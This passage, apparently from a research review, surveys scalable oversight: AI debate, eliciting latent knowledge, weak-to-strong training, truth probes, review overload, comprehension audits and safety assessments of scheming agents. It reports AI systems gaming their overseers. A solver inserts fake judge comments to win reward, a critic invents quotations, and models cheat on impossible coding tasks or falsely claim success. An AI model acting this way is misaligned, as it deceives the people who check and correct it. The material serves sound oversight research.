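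Guan and colleagues assume that the person's answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues work out what happens when the person checking makes mistakes. In a simple version of their model, a reviewer carries out k checks and accepts a claim only if it passes all of them. A check done properly lets a false claim through with probability at most p, and the reviewer makes a mistake with probability at most e. If the AI always provides what the reviewer asks for, then

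P(accept a false claim) ≤ (p + e)^k

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (1 − e)^k

More checks make both probabilities smaller, so a careful review also rejects more true claims.

Suppose, for example, that an AI says the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C. The reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For tables with 100 rows and columns, this takes about 30,000 small steps, compared with a million for the full multiplication. A wrong C passes this check at most half the time, whatever the AI does.

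If the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks, five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to at most 3.8%, and a right answer has at least a 90% chance of getting through. If the reviewer makes a mistake in 10% of checks, those limits become 7.8% and 59%. Splitting the work up could therefore lose much of its benefit if reviewers get tired and make more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show when several small checks are safer than one big one, but they assumed how demanding each check would be and didn't measure it with real people.

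The multiplication test works so well because a single wrong entry makes half of all possible checks fail. Random checking is less effective in the conference timetable example. If the timetable breaks one of 200 requirements, a random check has a 0.5% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to be 95% sure of finding it, so it would be better to go through all 200 requirements.

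Nobody knows of a check that has a fixed chance of exposing a mistake in a policy recommendation. The economists could ask the adviser many probing questions, but they couldn't use the formulas to calculate how much confidence its good answers justified.

### Training AI systems through debate

So far, the AIs have only had to win one debate at a time. If developers train them by rewarding wins, they will also learn what the judge tends to believe. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version at the start of training. The judge also became more accurate.

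In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. An AI solved difficult maths problems, and a weaker AI judge decided how much reward each solution earned. In one version, the AI only had to convince the judge. In the other, a critic argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in either kind of training.

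Without a critic, the AI learned to fool the judge, and its answers became less accurate even as its reward rose. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The AI's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an AI trained on the real answers. The gain of about two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability would matter more on tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

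Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words to get this result. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because their length swayed the judge. The researchers think debaters will learn to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed even within the limit, inventing quotations from the solver.

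A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the problems were easier and that the model could already solve most of them before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting how much it could reason before answering.

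Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggest a varied jury to reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges who discussed each debate. In single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion helped. Judges who share a model probably share many of its mistakes, though the mixed panels also differed in the personalities the researchers assigned.

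The judge limits what even a good critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic on its own, using the real answers. It learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when they rewarded it for that directly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard for it to change.

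## Can training aim at what the system knows instead of what people approve?

A critic can show a judge more of an answer's flaws, but the judge still decides which answers to reward. Developers could instead try to train an AI system to report what it has worked out, even when people would believe something else. If the central bank's adviser had already calculated that a popular policy would raise unemployment, the economists could ask it instead of finding the flaw themselves. But to reward honest answers, someone has to know which answers are honest.

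### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. The AI uses a second model, the *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI learns to choose actions whose footage looks good to them.

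Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. People would rate both kinds of action equally, because the footage looks the same. But the predictor must have taken the picture into account, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. ARC calls such information *latent knowledge*, because the system has it but its output doesn't reveal it.

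The owner could install more cameras, but would then need ever more sensors to guard against their own security system. ARC would rather train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer, for instance because a weaker AI had run the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

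| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data can include only cases like the first two, because people would label the third wrongly. The two reporters give identical answers in those cases, so adding more of them cannot separate the two. If people also mislabel 100 of 10,000 training videos, training favours the simulator, because a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator matches 9,900.

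### Trying to fool the simulator

One proposed fix is to collect cases where most people would be fooled but somebody knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing suspicious. A reporter that imitates the observer will say that the diamond is safe, and training will penalise that answer because it contradicts the operator's label.

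ARC's counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds the ninth and agrees with the operator every time. It fails only later, when the AI tampers with the camera using physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but the predictor might still learn faster than the assistants could explain.

ARC therefore also looked for ways to favour the translator without relying on the data. A human simulator needs a model of how a person thinks, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so developers could favour simpler reporters. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary entry for "diamond" might be longer than the model of the person. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator gives different answers in situations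 that look the same to people. But a bad reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass the training, but not that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which kind of reporter would result. They reject any method with a plausible way to fail because they want one that works no matter how capable AI becomes. Developers who only need a method that usually works have to find out which kind of reporter training produces in practice.

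### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, investigated this at OpenAI by using a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors:

1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained the same strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could do.

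They then calculated how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or 67%. A student no better than its teacher recovers 0%. The measure can make small gains look large. If the ceiling were 62%, a student scoring 61.5% would recover 75% of the gap while getting almost as many questions wrong as its teacher.

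The students came from the GPT-4 family, and they nearly always beat their teachers, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
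| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

A student can beat its teacher because it learned a great deal before this training starts, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The results were weakest on predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding students for being confident in their own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It sometimes made results worse when the two models were closer in size. For chess, training in steps helped, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

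### Will the student copy the teacher's mistakes?

A student that learned to match its teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover none of the gap. The experiment showed signs of this when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but nobody can identify that moment without the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the same concern with mathematical results showing that the teacher has to be fairly good and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

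How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes contain no rule to learn, but if the teacher always approves answers with a long list of references, the student can easily learn to do the same. Early tests by Burns and colleagues fit this, as students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which is encouraging. But human mistakes would probably be much easier for GPT-4 to imitate than a small model's, because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and had no similar practice in predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their tasks drew on knowledge that people may already have written down. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to bring out.

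The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on poor labels can become more accurate than those labels, but much weaker evidence that training on human labels would produce ARC's translator rather than its simulator.

### Learning from easy cases

Developers can also avoid poor labels by training on easy cases, which people can label well, and hoping the training carries over to hard ones. This is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using only statements that one number is larger than another. The classifier then had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones.

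With the larger of two Llama models, it scored 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen safe sequence would look safer than a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. With the smaller model, it scored only 0.67. It is remarkable that comparing numbers helps with computer security at all, but the difference between the two scores shows how much the result can depend on the model.

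The researchers could calculate those scores because they knew which sequences were malicious. Without such labels, they couldn't have told whether the classifier was working. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection to the whole approach. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task that is easy to mark. But if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, the AI could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. Unless someone can mark the experiments, the developers won't know that the training has failed.

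Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to address this: understand generalisation well enough to predict when training on an easy task will carry over to a hard one, or get better at judging the hard task, for example through debate. Training on the easy task could still be useful alongside debate, because debating a sample of answers to check the training could take much less work than debating every answer used in it.

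Developers can also test a system on increasingly difficult questions that experts can still mark with effort. This test can't distinguish the translator from the simulator, because they differ only on questions that the experts would get wrong. If a system gets 95% right on school problems, 90% on university problems and 85% on recent research problems, developers could reasonably hope for about 80% on the next level, but the translator and the simulator would both produce this trend.

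### Letting a model write its own labels

Another option is to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training examples. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.) Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together as well as possible, using the score

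U = αP − I

To calculate P, the method hides each label in turn, computes the model's probability for that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α is the weight on P.

Suppose a model has to label four claims: 17 × 6 = 102, 17 × 6 = 112, 14 × 5 = 70 and 14 × 5 = 80. Calling both 102 and 112 true would be a contradiction. If the model calls 102 and 70 true and the others false, the labels follow an obvious rule, so it might give each label a 90% probability given the other three. P, the sum of the log probabilities, is then 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. Calling 112 and 70 true and the others false also avoids contradictions, but follows no obvious rule. If the model could only guess at each label, with a 50% probability, P would be 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.77, which is a worse score.

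There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The researchers then trained the model on the final labels and compared it with a copy trained on labels from an answer key or from people.

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with ICM |
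|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% (answer key) | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (answer key) | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (answer key) | 79.7% |

The researchers thought these results looked too good to be true, so one of them reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

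The blog task is the most relevant because people are bad at it. Five annotators, whose labels were perfectly consistent, got only 60% right on a sample of 100 test examples. The model did much better without anyone telling it the answers, so ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. The result for helpful replies is less relevant because the "correct" answer there was the majority view of four people.

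Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model with ICM and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. A different reward model gave these scores, so they don't directly measure whether the assistant's answers were true.

ICM can't find a rule that the model wouldn't already associate with the task. When researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. A more serious problem arises if another rule is more obvious to the model than truth. Labeling claims by what most people believe, for example, also produces labels that fit together, but it marks popular myths as true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that methods like ICM succeed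 when the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the process that generates the data. If those expectations contain the same errors as human writing, optimizing for coherence won't remove them.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that they had trouble reproducing ICM and suspect that leakage may explain some of its success on common misconceptions. They also found that a simpler method produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. In this method, the model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide to label the examples again, and repeats. The researchers warn that such methods may fail where people's false beliefs are consistent and prominent. Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, co-wrote both this paper and the original ICM paper.

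### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model's words may only repeat what people would say, researchers can look at its internal activity instead. A *truthfulness probe* is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside a model as it processes a claim and returns a score for how true the claim is. Probes usually need labelled examples, but a method from 2022, *contrast-consistent search*, does without them. It takes a question and records the model's activity twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no". It then looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

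(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ is the probe's probability that "yes" is right, and p₋ is its probability that "no" is right. The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Many people wrongly think the colour red makes bulls angry. For the question of whether it does, a probe for truth might give "yes" 5% and "no" 95%, while a probe for popular belief might give the reverse. Both score 0.0025, so the score doesn't favour the probe for truth. This is ARC's problem again, with a probe in place of the reporter. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and his colleagues showed that, in practice, contrast-consistent search sometimes found a probe for whether a character in the prompt agreed with a claim.

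Canavan and colleagues ran harder tests on several kinds of probe and on the simpler method that Shrivastava and colleagues had found, but not on ICM itself.

- **Distracting features.** The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually made a difference of less than five points.
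- **Political statements.** When the prompt asked whether politicians' and other public statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **Rare dangers.** When at least 99% of the command sequences available for training were safe, no method scored above 0.75 at spotting malicious ones, except the classifier trained on comparing numbers.
- **Questions with no factual answer.** The researchers mixed maths problems with claims about what governments ought to do. The methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

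Combining several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped in some cases, but not reliably. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are now old, and the researchers admit that some of the mixtures were artificial. Their warning about silent failure doesn't depend on those details. Without an answer key, they would not have discovered that the probes were sorting statements by politics. The same probe would still return confident scores on a question nobody can answer.

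Probes can also miss things a model can work out. When Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct answers for some of their language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% when the researchers retrained the whole model. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that might not need a reporter or a truth probe. The predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in the room. If it predicts the same footage for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the system could raise an alarm. People would then only need to recognise that something was different, though many unusual reasons would be harmless.

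### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

Developers could also train models to say when they have failed, which models don't yet do reliably. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Impossible tasks are useful for training because the developers know that any claim of success is false. They can reward a model for saying that it failed, and keep this reward separate from the one for the task so that admitting failure doesn't lower the task reward. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier research that used a similar approach for questions beyond a model's abilities. Training on labelled examples reduced but did not eliminate made-up answers, and one 2024 method gave models a special way to say "I don't know".

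But this training too would reward both a model that admits every mistake it has detected and one that admits only the mistakes a checker would find. Developers could tell them apart by planting mistakes that the checkers don't know about, as ARC's vault operator did, but they can plant only mistakes that somebody understands. Even the first model can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### Is there always a belief to report?

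All these methods assume that the system has its own internal answer to the question. In the vault example, this is reasonable, because the predictor can't forecast the fake footage without somehow accounting for the theft. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to questions like whether the theft happened, which have plain answers that people would understand.

The predictor may still not have anything that corresponds neatly to a human idea. A person thinks about where the diamond is, while the predictor might represent what is at every point in space. In that case, a translator could search all the points for the diamond. Translation might be much harder if an AI forecast elections from patterns in society that didn't include what individual voters want.

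It is even less clear what a language model believes, because it learned by predicting what people write. Its statements may express something it has worked out, or only what a person would probably say next. Its answers may also depend on how the question is worded. When GPT-4 gave contradictory probabilities in the consistency tests by Fluri and colleagues, it may have had a settled estimate and expressed it badly, or had no estimate until asked.

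Researchers can look for evidence of what a system believes in how it uses the same information elsewhere. ARC considers it most likely that a system knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event it says didn't happen. If the central bank's adviser said a policy wouldn't raise unemployment but forecast a surge in unemployment benefit claims, the economists would have good reason to think it had worked out more than it was saying. If none of its other forecasts reflected higher unemployment, it might have no hidden knowledge to elicit.

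Some questions have no factual answer. Whether to accept higher unemployment in return for lower inflation depends partly on what people value, and an honest adviser could only describe the likely results of each choice. That description could be sincere but wrong, so the economists would still need to know how often the adviser's forecasts come true.

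## Can people still vouch for research that AI systems carry out?

The central bank's economists could spend a week on each policy that their adviser proposes. Companies that use AI to write software and run experiments have far more work to review. A reviewer who could check any single piece may not have time to check them all, so mistakes that a check would have caught can get through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

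### Twice the work for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

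The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table scales the company's approximate figures to a starting point of 100 pull requests.

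| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. AI review tools took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but the records don't show whether they did.

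The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also point out that the merge rate measures approval, so it is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automated. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the code is in use, but they don't count faults that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

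Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found less change. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. The rate was lowest for accounts that merged hundreds of pull requests a quarter, where it fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026.

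Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for code with no detected AI use and 36% for code with detected AI use. This suggests that people were paying less attention to each line, but the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to discuss. Some of the code with no detected AI use was probably AI-written too, because many tools leave no trace.

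*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Review rates therefore seem to depend heavily on which projects researchers study and how they count a review.

### Supervising without understanding

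AI companies now use their own systems for research as well as coding. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand the work. The figure, which is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, doesn't show how often people understood it.

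Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and it didn't make them significantly faster on average. Experienced researchers working in their own field may not lose as much, since they already have those skills, but they may use them less. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more.

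### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research. An audit would work as follows:

1. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so the team can't cram for it.
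3. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what they built, why they built it that way and what they found. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

Different team members can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important part.

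If a share p of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditing is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

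One of the paper's fictional examples shows what an audit could add to ordinary review. A team has built a system that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and all the automatic tests have passed. An auditor asks what happens when a run stops early, and the team leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a model could rank first because of scores on tests it never took. Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit.

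In a second example, a team passes despite a mistake. An engineer gets a strange result, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports only that one. She can't justify leaving out the first result, but she understands what was done and can discuss the problem. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team, because they are testing its understanding, not its scientific judgement.

An audit could therefore pass a team that understands its work but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Auditors also wouldn't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't. Secret work could escape the audits, although large projects need computing power that would be hard to hide.

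Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, so its real failure rate is unknown. But it would address a gap in the records, where an approval looks the same whether or not the person understood what they approved.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

A research project also needs someone to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and notice when an approach isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

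They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to GPUs for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the researchers who ran the study gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

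The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed this paper, called that "a huge leap". Like the claim that a program has no flaws, the agent's conclusion covers every possibility, so a few failed attempts aren't enough to support it.

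Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their papers failed because of poor judgement, which the experts could easily see.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written both papers. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which might have made them less open to a different approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made nearly all the same kinds of mistake. More capable models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

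Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees each time judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that got in.

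The agents could ask for AI reviews of their drafts, including from a copy that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing their methods.

AI reviewers could save people a lot of work if they can recognise bad research. But both papers that Kirgis and colleagues gave them were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right. The test would have had to include good papers to show whether the reviewers could recognise them.

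### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Leading proposals for making very powerful AI safe rely on AI agents to do much of the research. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine one such plan, based partly on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The plan starts with an agent that people have confirmed isn't *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This agent helps people study a more capable one, which then helps them study the next.

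At each stage, the research has to produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts that agent to work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent ever tries to sabotage the research. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which people judge with systematic errors.
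2. AI agents trained on those judgements will make mistakes that people don't notice.
3. These mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones human researchers make.
4. Developers can't safely rely on trial and error to expose them.

If these are right, people may approve an assessment after careful review and still put a dangerous system to work.

The main argument for the first premise is that developers can't easily measure what they care about. They can't put an AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the new system. By contrast, a researcher who wants to make a model better at coding can measure how well it codes.

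The second premise follows from how RLHF works. For the third, Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

- Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so may not look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Agents that share the same training and data are likely to make the same mistakes.
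- AI can produce so much research that people can't see how all the pieces depend on one another.
- Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing supports the first reason, and the software company's figures show how quickly the amount of work can exceed what people can review. But unfamiliar mistakes could be easier to spot if they look odd. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas in the shadow evaluations, called the agent's choices "bizarre" and rejected it.

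Arguments that people can't follow are a more serious concern in AI safety research than in mathematics. Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis against an agreed statement, but nobody has stated precisely what it would mean for an AI to be safe.

The fourth premise concerns trial and error, which is how science normally recovers from bad judgement. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the failure that reveals the mistake could be catastrophic.

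Developers can still learn from smaller failures by fixing them and testing again. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. It is harder to know whether methods that work on these models will still work on a system that is better at research than its supervisors. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for the jump to much more capable systems, and weaker for the small steps intended in the plan. But small steps help only if each assessment is accurate, since every later one depends on it.

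### When reviewers share a mistake

One precaution is to have several people or AI systems check each result. As with labelers, this helps less if the checkers make the same mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers each approve 20% of the wrong claims they see. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve a wrong claim only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a false belief they all share, so that 10% of wrong claims fool all of them. For the other 90%, each reviewer must be wrong 11.1% of the time to keep their overall rate at 20%. The chance that all three approve a wrong claim is then

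0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

This is about 13 times higher than if they were independent, even though each reviewer is exactly as reliable as before.

If half the claims are right and reviewers always approve the right ones, a claim with one approval has an 83% chance of being right. With three approvals, the chance is 99% if the reviewers are independent but only 91% if they share a false belief. Adding a hundred reviewers with the same belief would leave it at 91%.

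The same problem can affect a whole body of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if every paper is correct and states its uncertainties properly, people could still go wrong when they combine the evidence.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. It then passes ten tests, each of which a scheming agent would pass half the time and a harmless agent would always pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that would let a scheming agent pass every test. If each test's overall chance of catching a scheming agent is still half, the chance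 that this agent is scheming falls only to about 1 in 41.

The developers would have underestimated the danger by a factor of 100 without making a mistake in any individual test. Rereading the ten papers more carefully might not help, because the mistake is in how the developers combined them.

Some of these connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hidden or appear only later. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, for example, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but people can only map the connections they know about. Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this, because they assume that the answers to smaller questions are easy to combine.

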